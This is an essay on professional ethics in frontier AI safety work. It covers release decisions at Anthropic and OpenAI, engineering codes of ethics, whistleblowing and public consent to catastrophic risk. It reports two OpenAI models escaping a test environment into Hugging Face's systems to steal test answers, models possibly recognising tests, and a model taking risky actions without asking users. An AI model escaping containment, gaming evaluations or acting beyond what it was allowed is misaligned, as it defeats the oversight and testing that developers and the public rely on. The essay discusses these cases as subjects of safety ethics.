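# Professional ethics in AI safety work, and the disputes between company safety teams and outside critics

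## AI safety teams, their critics and the decisions in dispute

Professional ethics in AI safety work concerns what people owe to others when their job is to make powerful AI systems less dangerous. Most of the contested cases come from frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety teams find, measure or reduce the dangers of their companies' own systems. Many of these employees think the systems they help build could cause a catastrophe, and so do many outside critics, who judge the companies' conduct publicly without working for them. But the two groups regularly disagree about whether a particular decision was right.

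### One release decision

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether to release Claude Opus 4.6, a model for programming, research and office work. Its policy required it to judge first whether the model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, a threshold the company calls AI R&D-4. One worry behind such thresholds is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, with each generation perhaps arriving faster than the last. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that the same prospect troubled the AI company employees who signed a public statement in July 2026.

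Anthropic tested its models on a set of automated tasks, and a score below a fixed level showed that a model had not reached the threshold. Opus 4.6 roughly reached that level, so the tasks no longer settled the matter. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complicated work and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with the tools then available or expected soon. Some thought it could with good enough scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. An experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on one automated test, which gave their view some support. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold and released it.

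Sixteen colleagues are a small sample, and they worked for the company that wanted to release the model, but they also knew the job better than outsiders could. Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out capabilities with confidence, and that staff under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a different default. The company reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. That default would have changed Opus 4.6's label more than its safeguards, because the model already had the security protections that AI R&D-4 calls for and Anthropic had prepared the other requirement, a written argument about the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic planned to publish that argument shortly after the launch.

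Specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report, a separate internal team criticised the report, and the company consulted outside experts. Government testers in Britain and the United States also examined the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then made the decision. The people who would suffer if they were wrong, which for a catastrophic risk means nearly everyone, had no part in it.

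Decisions of this kind have since become routine. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, although it held its judgement about biological weapons "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with goals or behaviour their makers did not intend, from very low to low. OpenAI faced a different question that month, which was whether the safeguards for its Astra model were good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that, after further tests, the company now believed the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

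### The work of a safety team

Safety teams spend much of their time testing models for dangerous abilities. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff ran a biological "uplift trial", which measures how much a model helps people with a hazardous task. The model helped slightly less than its predecessor had, and it still made errors serious enough to ruin the resulting protocols. Other staff, who look for bad behaviour, reviewed thousands of transcripts and found that the model sometimes took risky actions on a computer without asking the user first.

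Safety staff also try to train such behaviour out. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Where training is not reliable enough, staff build filters against misuse. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters sent questions on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the share of sessions affected at under 5 per cent on average and acknowledged that the filters would catch some harmless requests.

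Some safety work starts long before a model is released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out a sequence of containing models in isolated environments during research, testing and monitoring them closely once staff use them, and guarding against misuse once the public does. Nolan reported that containment failed in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Members of OpenAI's safety staff then helped investigate.

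Much of what outsiders know about safety teams' work comes from documents that safety staff write. A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. The one for Opus 4.6 runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic's published responsible scaling policy (RSP), which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary, sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models grow more capable. OpenAI's counterpart is its Preparedness Framework. Both policies use thresholds. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must first have certain protections in place.

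A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators and engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases. OpenAI wants something like one before each major training run continues, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats the full standard as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has yet studied. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is probably the risk report, introduced with the third version of its RSP in February 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case on misalignment into eight numbered claims, so readers who disagree can identify which claim they dispute. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more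 often than Anthropic believes.

### Who decides

Safety staff advise, and executives usually decide. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A board committee oversees those decisions under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. The details may have changed since then, because OpenAI was rewriting the document by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If Anthropic goes ahead partly because a model adds little to existing danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Reviewers for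 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

A reasonable argument for leaving the decision with executives is that a safety team mainly studies a release's risks, and somebody has to weigh those against the benefits and answer for the result. But the same executives also answer for revenue, so the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI's leadership to lose its power to override the advisory group.

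Some staff share the concern. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that some feared executives would put profit first. A reporter's unnamed sources are not a reliable measure of how common a view is, but two dozen are too many to dismiss as a few malcontents. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even to its own detriment.

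Executives also control how a safety team is structured. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team* that, in both accounts, senior staff in separate areas now hold the responsibilities. The dispute is over whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

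Safety staff have less power than their job titles suggest. In late 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. The duties included setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs more safeguards or limits on its release (SiliconANGLE, 2025). On paper that is close to a veto, but executives can overrule a critical report. The holder's real influence probably comes from the evidence in the report, which executives will have seen when they decide.

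### The critics

Researchers and campaigners who want AI development halted or slowed are the most visible critics of the frontier companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause since 2023, gives the companies letter grades twice a year. In July 2026 its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. No company did better than a D+ on plans for preventing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Companies earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so the grades partly measure agreement with the institute.

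Scholars of present harms object to the focus on future catastrophe. They are concerned with injuries that people suffer now, such as discrimination by automated systems, surveillance, and the deaths behind lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. Engineers from older safety disciplines tend to criticize the method. In their fields, the builder has to show that a machine is safe before anyone runs it, and a survey of 16 colleagues would provide little of the evidence required. Advocates of open-source AI want developers to publish models for anyone to download and study, and they suspect that talk of danger serves to keep a powerful technology in a few companies' hands. A company cannot satisfy all of these critics at once, because a measure that pleases the first group, such as withholding a model, is what open-source advocates object to.

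Former employees are harder to classify as safety staff or outside critics. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who then wrote a letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to tell staff plainly how they may deal with outsiders. They did not ask it to stop building AI. The letter gives only their side of the dismissals.

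Their careers also show that people move between AI companies and outside organisations. Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. Apollo is a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the company that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. In November 2026 four such organisations, Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, began assessments on OpenAI's premises, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Evaluators see more than ordinary critics do, but the company sets the terms of their access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but that the pilot looked much more restrictive.

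### Professional duty, company duty and the law

People who argue about a release often don't distinguish between what the law requires, what the company has promised and what a particular employee ought to do.

The law applies mainly to the company. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) sets out the rules for company staff. California's SB 53 covers any developer that has begun to train a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's own rules became enforceable in August 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect at the start of 2027.

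A company's duties can be wider than this, because it can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI therefore keeps both a Frontier Governance Framework, which is its official framework under the California law, and a Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that may go beyond legal requirements. It is not obvious how far a regulator could enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

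The law mostly offers individual employees protection. Under SB 53, a California employee who works on risk may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's Attorney General or federal authorities, and the company may not retaliate. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, nothing requires the employee to report it. Whether they should is a question of professional duty, which is what a person owes others because of their expertise and position, regardless of what their contract or the law requires.

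The Opus 4.6 survey illustrates how professional ethics can require more than the law or company procedure does. Suppose one of the 16 respondents had thought the question too narrow because better scaffolding was only months away. Answering it as asked would have been legal and would have followed the company's procedure. A conscientious professional might still have felt obliged to raise the concern and, if the executives went ahead anyway, to decide what to do next.

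### The questions in dispute

The conflicts between safety staff, their employers and their critics come down to these questions:

- Do professional codes of ethics bind AI safety staff, and what do such codes require?
- May a company expose the public to a serious risk that the public has not accepted?
- Is it right to work for a company whose course one thinks dangerous, and does it matter that somebody else would take the job?
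- What care do researchers owe to people whom their tests and publications could harm?
- How frank must staff and companies be about risks that they cannot measure well?
- When may a company change a safety promise?
- When should an employee keep a confidence, report a danger outside the company, or resign?
- How independent are the evaluators and critics on whom the public relies?
- Which harms should safety work put first?
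- Why do insiders and critics with the same fears judge the same company so differently?

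## What professional codes of ethics require, and whom they bind

AI safety staff have no established professional body of their own, so the codes of ethics nearest to their work come from computing and engineering. A code of ethics states what a professional body's members must and must not do. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for people who work in computing, adopted its current code in 2018 and intends it for all computing professionals, including non-members (ACM, 2018). IEEE, which began as a society of electrical engineers and now covers most technical fields, last revised its much shorter code in 2020. The two organisations wrote a joint code for software engineers in 1999. The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* sets out duties for "anyone claiming to be or aspiring to be a software engineer", which describes many safety staff.

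The National Society of Professional Engineers, which represents licensed engineers in the United States, has a more detailed code, which it last revised in July 2019. The rulings its Board of Ethical Review publishes on short case descriptions show how the society interprets the code.

### The clauses

All four codes contain some form of the paramount clause, which puts public safety, health and welfare before duties to an employer or client. They differ more on what the clause implies.

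| Subject | ACM | IEEE | Software engineering code (IEEE Computer Society) | NSPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | The public good is the paramount consideration | Hold public safety, health and welfare paramount | Serve the employer in ways consistent with the public interest | Hold public safety, health and welfare paramount; act as the employer's faithful agent |
| Avoiding harm | Minimise all harm; make sure any intended harm is justified | Avoid injuring others by false or malicious actions | Approve software only with a well-founded belief that it is safe | Do not complete or sign plans that fall short of engineering standards |
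| Evaluating risk | Evaluate systems thoroughly, with special care for machine learning | Be realistic in estimates | Ensure adequate testing; give the uncertainty of estimates | No general clause |
| Competence | Disclose any lack of expertise | Be qualified, or disclose limitations first | Work within one's competence | Work within one's competence |
| Honesty | Disclose capabilities, limitations and problems to the appropriate parties | Make honest claims; correct errors | Avoid deceptive, speculative or vacuous claims | Include all relevant information in reports |
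| Confidentiality | Keep secrets unless they are evidence of a breach of law, company rules or the code | No clause on employers' secrets | Keep secrets where the law and the public interest allow | Keep secrets unless the law or the code authorises disclosure |
| Reporting danger | Report signs of risk; whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act | Disclose dangers promptly | Disclose actual or potential dangers to appropriate persons or authorities | If overruled where life or property is in danger, notify the employer and any other appropriate authority |

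Only the ACM code has a rule about machine learning, which calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of such systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them often as people use it, "or it should not be deployed". Frontier models fit that description well, but a company that monitors a model closely after release could reasonably argue that it has complied.

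Professional bodies have continued to work on AI, though mostly on how engineers should use it. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a ruling released in 2025, concerns an environmental engineer who drafted a report and some designs with AI tools. The board faulted the engineer for giving the tool a client's private information and for barely checking the designs, which lacked required safety features. In July 2025 North Carolina's licensing board for engineers told licence holders to keep records of how they assess AI tools and check the results. In April 2026 Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code, and ICE (2026) gave the rise of AI as one of the reasons. In Ontario, Bansod (2026) told the engineers' regulator that an earlier call to add a section on AI to its code had produced no progress. People who train or test frontier models get little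 guidance from any of this on what they owe to people outside the company, so they have to rely on the older general clauses.

### When managers overrule a safety engineer

Suppose a safety engineer believes the tests for a new model are inadequate, perhaps because the model can often detect when it is being tested. The engineer asks for another month. The managers listen, disagree and keep the release date. Nobody has broken the law, and the engineer can show that the company does not know whether the model is dangerous, but cannot show that it is.

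The software engineering code is the most demanding in this case. The engineer may approve the model only with a well-founded belief that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests, and may endorse only documents they agree with. An engineer with serious doubts therefore could not approve the release or endorse a passage in the system card that presents the tests as sufficient. If they reasonably believed the model posed a potential danger, they would also have to disclose it to "appropriate persons or authorities". The code forbids managers to punish anyone for raising ethical concerns about a project.

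Under the ACM code, the engineer must report the risk and should normally try existing channels before breaking a company rule. If the leaders do nothing, going outside the company "may be necessary", which reads more like permission than a duty. The confidentiality clause makes an exception for evidence that someone has broken the law, company rules or the code, but it has no separate exception for evidence of danger. The engineer could argue that releasing a model with unpredictable risks and poor monitoring itself breaches the code. Whether the information stays secret would then depend on how the engineer interprets a vague clause.

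IEEE members must promptly disclose any factors that might endanger the public. The code does not specify to whom, or what to do if a manager overrules them. An engineer who has told a manager about weak tests has done everything the code requires on a narrow reading, but on a broad reading should also tell the public.

NSPE's rulings give more practical help. *Software Design Testing* (1996) concerns an engineer whose software for nuclear, air and water facilities passed the existing tests but might fail new draft standards. Further tests would take at least six months. The board decided that the engineer had to explain why the tests were needed and recommend them, without letting the cost to the company affect that technical judgement. The AI engineer has already met these requirements.

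A later ruling, Case 16-10, is closer still. An engineer noticed erratic performance in a new consumer product that had passed the company's standard tests, and the company refused to run more tests because of cost and delay. NSPE's board found the refusal "not unreasonable" because no government or industry standards covered the product and the engineer had not demonstrated a clear danger. The board said that an engineer who believed in good faith that the product was dangerous should still report it to the proper government agency. After resigning, the engineer could also testify at a public hearing on safety standards, but could not disclose information covered by a confidentiality agreement with the company.

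This reasoning favours AI companies, because there are few agreed standards for testing frontier models. It also means that the newer and less understood a technology is, the easier it becomes to refuse further tests. The ACM code, by contrast, treats unpredictable risk as a reason to hold a system back. That seems better suited to frontier AI, where the lack of standards is part of the danger.

Recent law may narrow the gap. If a large developer had promised in its published safety framework to run the tests that the engineer wants, California's SB 53 would require it to keep that promise, so skipping the tests would breach a standard. The case would then be more like one from 1976 that the board discussed in the same ruling, in which an engineer found that a factory's waste would breach water-quality standards. The company ended the engineer's contract and told the authorities that the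 discharge met the standards. The board held that the engineer had to report the findings.

The NSPE board also expects engineers to be patient. In Case 08-10, an engineer found that a valve on an infant respirator might be in the wrong place. A month after the first warning, nothing had changed, and hundreds of new respirators were on the market. The engineer threatened to go to a federal regulator unless the company acted promptly. The board called the threat unethical because the engineer had not yet tried the company's other internal channels. That advice is harder to follow at an AI company, where an internal appeal could easily take longer than the decision it was meant to change. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September.

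The board has, however, harshly criticized engineers who stay quiet about obvious hazards. In one such case, NSPE said that engineers who give in to pressure from the public or an employer, despite believing there is great danger, abandon their most fundamental duty. Its guidance on disclosure also takes a firmer position on secrets than Case 16-10 does, holding that an employer's restrictions cannot block a report of danger to the public.

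None of the codes states how probable a danger must be before a clause applies. This matters in AI safety, where the worry is often a small chance of an enormous harm. Two engineers who both put the risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand could read the same clause and disagree about whether it applied. The codes do support a written objection that explains which tests are missing and why, an appeal to more senior managers, and a refusal to endorse claims the engineer does not believe. They give much less guidance on when to go outside the company.

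### Why the codes bind weakly

An engineer who ignored these codes would probably suffer no professional penalty, because people can build and test frontier models without joining any of these societies. Members who break the rules face modest sanctions. Under the enforcement procedures ACM had in place in 2022, penalties range from a letter of admonishment, through bans on attending conferences or publishing in the society's journals, to expulsion. After a full hearing, three-fourths of the society's Council must agree before a penalty takes effect. The society may also decline a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in the dispute, and this exception could apply to almost any dispute inside an AI company.

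Expulsion is a serious threat only to people who need professional standing to work. American states license engineers, and a licensed engineer who endangers the public can lose the right to practise. But many states exempt engineers who work for a manufacturer on its own products, so plenty of conventional engineers never need a licence either.

Software engineers came close to having a licensing system. Texas recognised software engineering as a licensed discipline in 1998. ACM's leaders opposed licensing the following year. They thought it was premature because the field had no settled body of knowledge to examine, and they doubted that it would make software more reliable. In 2000 ACM left its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, which was working to make software engineering a profession. The national council that writes engineering exams introduced one for software engineers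 in 2013 and dropped it after the April 2019 sitting. Only 81 people had taken the exam when the council announced the decision.

Hardly anyone took the software licensing exam because hardly anyone needed to pass it, so the low turnout doesn't show that licensing cannot work for software. But ACM's objection about the body of knowledge applies more strongly to AI safety. For example, exam questions about the automated tasks that Anthropic outgrew with Opus 4.6 would already be out of date.

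### The comparison with medicine

People who want stronger codes for AI often take medicine as their model. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the comparison fails. At least 84 initiatives had by then published ethical principles for AI, and many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because medicine has four things that AI development lacks: common aims and duties to a client, a professional history with established norms, proven methods of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. AI companies have changed a good deal since 2019, and some of the four points now describe them better than others.

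Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the patient's interest. Mittelstadt pointed out that AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and that a company's main duties are to its shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, but members of the public cannot sue if the directors strike the balance badly. Safety teams share the aim of reducing danger, which resembles a profession's aim. But they rarely make the final decision, so Mittelstadt's point still holds for the company as a whole.

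Mittelstadt's historical argument also mostly holds. Medical ethics grew out of particular disasters. Nazi experiments led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, led to US rules on human research in the 1970s. Mittelstadt thought AI had had no comparable moment. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models may be one, and OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework within weeks. But the framework was a company policy, and no professional body responded with a rule that would bind individual researchers at other companies.

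The most outdated of Mittelstadt's complaints is the one about methods. In 2019 a typical commitment was that AI should be "fair" or respect "human dignity", and developers had to work out what this meant. Frontier companies now publish capability thresholds, test results and numbered safety arguments that a critic can dispute line by line. Still, Mittelstadt asked for proven methods, and staff surveys like the one for Opus 4.6 are not a proven method.

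Accountability has improved for companies but hardly at all for individuals. California and the European Union can now fine a frontier developer. A negligent doctor may face a malpractice claim and lose the right to practise, but a safety researcher who signs a careless evaluation faces no similar penalty. Mittelstadt might not see this as the main gap. In the same paper, he warns that codes for individuals can steer attention towards unethical people and away from unethical business models, and he calls for an ethics of organisations as well. The overruled engineer, for example, behaved properly, and the disputed decision was the managers' responsibility.

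### Whether codes change what people do

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the ACM code affects developers' choices. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States and asked them to imagine having just become lead developer at a fictional company. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and let them open the full text. All participants then read 11 short scenarios, such as one about whether to write software that cheats an emissions test, and for each chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

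The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario, for students or professionals. Removing the two students who had not opened the code or spent at least 30 seconds on the project page did not change the result.

The experiment is good evidence that showing people the code once does not have a large effect, but weaker evidence that it has no effect at all. In the scenario about a responsibility to report, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose the more popular answer, against 33 of 56 in the comparison group. The gap could be chance or a modest effect that the study was too small to confirm. The comparison group had also just read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the ACM text adds to a general reminder to behave well.

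Only 39 of the 105 professionals knew before the study that the ACM had a code. Nineteen of the students mentioned having heard of "Dieselgate", the scandal in which Volkswagen programmed cars to cheat emissions tests. None of those 19 was willing to write the cheating software, a statistically significant difference from the other students. A vivid case may teach people more than a clause in a code does, but the researchers did not assign knowledge of the scandal at random, and students who follow such news may simply be more careful people.

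Other research points to the workplace as the main influence. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) which found that having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforced it and made it part of its culture. In *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work in software and interviewed 21. They found that many could identify ethical problems but lacked the power to resolve them, partly because of insecure jobs and their employers' incentives. The overruled engineer also lacks that power, so being given the code again would not help.

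### Davis on why professions have codes

The philosopher Michael Davis replies to this kind of scepticism in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), which begins with the night before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, had recommended against launching in cold weather. A superior told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then agreed to the launch, and all seven people on board died.

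Davis argues that a code is an agreement among members of a profession, and that it is valuable because each member can expect the others to follow it. Most engineers would prefer not to cut corners on safety, but an engineer who refuses alone takes a large personal risk, because the employer can find someone more obliging. If engineers in general keep to the same rule, the employer gains little by replacing the one who objects, and the objector can say "no engineer would sign this" instead of "I would rather not". Each engineer therefore has a reason to want the rule. Davis adds that fairness requires anyone who benefits from colleagues' restraint to show the same restraint.

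The McNamara experiment does little to weaken this argument, because its participants answered alone, with no manager pressing them and no colleagues to rely on. A more serious problem is that the argument depends on many people following the rule. When few do, a conscientious engineer gets little protection, and the obligation of fairness weakens too. AI safety staff come from computer science, physics, philosophy and other fields, and many of them would not describe themselves as engineers.

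It may help that few people are qualified to run a frontier company's most important safety tests. Many of them know one another and move between the same small group of organisations, so a rule among them would not need the backing of a national profession. If all the staff who judge a model's abilities refused to give a verdict without recording their doubts, a manager could not easily single out anyone for objecting.

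Some of the duties also hold whether or not anyone else follows them. The software engineering code bases its obligations partly on the engineer's "humanity" and on the care owed to people the work affects. A researcher who knows that a safety claim is false does wrong by signing it, even if they belong to no professional society.

### Oaths, licences and personal sign-off

An oath is the easiest way to make a shared rule visible. In 2018 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then led the Allen Institute for AI, published a draft modelled on doctors' Hippocratic oath. Nobody can enforce such a promise, and the research on codes gives little reason to expect that an oath alone would change behaviour. But if most of a safety team publicly swore not to endorse evaluations they disbelieved, each member would know which colleagues had committed to that rule, which Davis thinks is the purpose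 of a code. A short, specific promise would do this better than a long list of ideals.

NSPE goes much further, arguing in a statement on AI that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Mittelstadt also suggested licensing, starting with developers of high-risk systems, and observed that it is odd to license doctors but not the people who build software to replace their judgement. NSPE has an interest here, because its members would be well placed to hold the new licences. The stronger objection is that a licence certifies mastery of an accepted method, and safety researchers still disagree about which methods work. An early exam might reward knowledge of obsolete tests and give the public false comfort, as ACM feared with software. It could also keep out some of the unconventional researchers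 who have found important problems.

A third approach is to make a named person responsible for each model. In comments to a US standards agency, NSPE proposed that a licensed engineer or certified individual should have the authority to approve or reject particular features of an AI project. Engineers call the underlying idea responsible charge. NSPE defines it as taking an active part from conception to completion and personally making or supervising the engineering decisions; reviewing the documents afterwards is not enough. Probably no one at a frontier company could meet that standard, because hundreds of people contribute to a model and training produces behaviour that none of them designed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model, but neither holds a licence that an outside body could revoke.

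A narrower certification seems more workable. Since 2016, British banking regulators have been able to penalise a named senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area, without expecting that person to understand every transaction. Because a person often cannot verify that a model is safe, an AI company could similarly have one safety lead certify facts that can be checked: that staff ran the tests as described, that the report includes the unfavourable results, and that it records any dissent.

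The arrangement would need to protect anyone who refuses to sign. Otherwise, executives could appoint a more agreeable signatory, or keep the existing one as someone to blame. Requiring the company to publish any refusal and the reasons for it would make both harder. It would also have helped the overruled engineer by putting the objection in the system card, where regulators and customers could read it.

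## Exposing the public to risk without its consent

An engineer could follow every clause of those codes and still be working on something the public never agreed to. This is the most serious charge against the frontier AI companies. It concerns their whole enterprise more than any single release, and it has four premises:

1. Many of the people who build frontier AI put the chance that it will cause a catastrophe at several per cent or more.
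2. The people exposed to this risk have not agreed to it.
3. Imposing such a risk on others requires their consent or the permission of a legitimate authority.
4. The companies have neither.

If all four are true, the companies are wronging the public now, whether or not a catastrophe ever happens.

### Consent and legitimate authority

Most of the support for the first premise comes from company leaders and former staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of AI going very badly. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, wrote that executives and senior researchers privately express fears that they tone down for the press.

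Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk from its models as low in August 2026. Both judgements can be sincere, because the rating covers Anthropic's current models and Amodei's figure covers the future of the technology. The charge is therefore much stronger against the plan to keep building more capable systems than against the release of a particular model such as Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave no figure for the danger that AI will take over AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, quotes the company's explanation that it does "not have consensus on a specific likelihood".

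The second premise is hard to dispute. A customer who accepts a chatbot's terms of service has not agreed to a risk of extinction, and people who have never used a chatbot face the same risk.

The third premise is too strong if it means that every exposed person must agree. Drivers put pedestrians at risk every day without asking them, and a society that required unanimous consent could hardly function. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable rule, under which everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this standard, since most people benefit from roads, the same traffic laws bind all drivers, and insurance compensates many victims. Frontier AI does worse, because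 the companies' owners and staff get far more of the gains than someone who has never used a chatbot, and no insurer could compensate anyone for extinction.

Where individual consent is impractical, a legitimate authority can sometimes decide for everyone. An elected government may approve a nuclear power station over the objections of people who live nearby, if it hears them and stays accountable for the decision. AI companies can reply that elected governments know about their work and allow it. California and the European Union regulate frontier AI, and government testers have examined some models. People in a free society don't normally need permission to do what the law doesn't forbid.

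But permitting something by silence is weaker than authorising it. California's SB 53 sets no level of risk that a developer's safety framework must achieve. No legislature has considered a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, or even 1 per cent, and voted to accept it. A vote in California also could not give consent on behalf of people in Kenya or Brazil. Anthropic itself seems to think the present arrangements are inadequate, since its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for independent reviews of developers' risk reports and a regulator with real enforcement powers. The fourth premise is therefore mostly right, although the charge can make the companies sound more lawless than they are.

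### The race-to-the-top argument

Amodei answers that the technology is coming anyway and that Anthropic makes it safer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an October 2026 reply to a critic in which Amodei called this strategy a "race to the top". The strategy is to raise standards across the industry by showing that it is possible to build AI responsibly, and Amodei wrote that this works far better when Anthropic is at the frontier.

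The argument depends on three claims: that other companies would build frontier AI even if Anthropic did not, that a careful company among the leaders can change how the others behave, and that the good it does this way outweighs the danger it adds through its own models and by speeding up its rivals.

Anthropic defended the second claim in its February 2026 risk report. It argued that rivals and governments are more likely to adopt a safety practice once somebody has shown that a company can use it and stay competitive, and that the work of making this possible has to happen inside a competitive company. Anthropic also argued that building leading models gives it credibility when it warns governments about them.

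According to Mowshowitz, the more recent examples in the August report include delaying the general release of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, while selected organisations used it to secure their software. Anthropic also cites its support for state safety laws and its refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company concluded that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz saw some merit in several of the examples but replied that Anthropic obviously could not be objective about that conclusion.

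Anthropic wrote in February that it might have to rely more on these benefits to make its case if the risks rose. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had since raised its rating of misalignment risk, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and that it was not slowing development broadly.

### A worked example

The race-to-the-top argument can be checked with simple arithmetic. The figures below assume a world population of 8.2 billion and are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of these probabilities.

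| | Chance of extinction if the company stays out | Chance if it takes part | Expected effect of taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company makes the race safer | 12% | 10% | 164 million lives saved |
| The company speeds up the race | 8% | 10% | 164 million lives lost |

In the first case, the company lowers the risk of killing everyone by two percentage points, which prevents 164 million expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion. Few people in history could claim to have done as much good. Yet the company is still taking part in a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, or 820 million expected deaths. In the second case, the company's entry makes rivals hurry, which adds 164 million expected deaths.

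In either case, people would see a careful company in a world with a 10 per cent chance of extinction. The cases differ in what would have happened without the company, which nobody can observe. So sincere employees could work for years at a company that was making matters worse, and critics could spend years attacking one that was saving lives.

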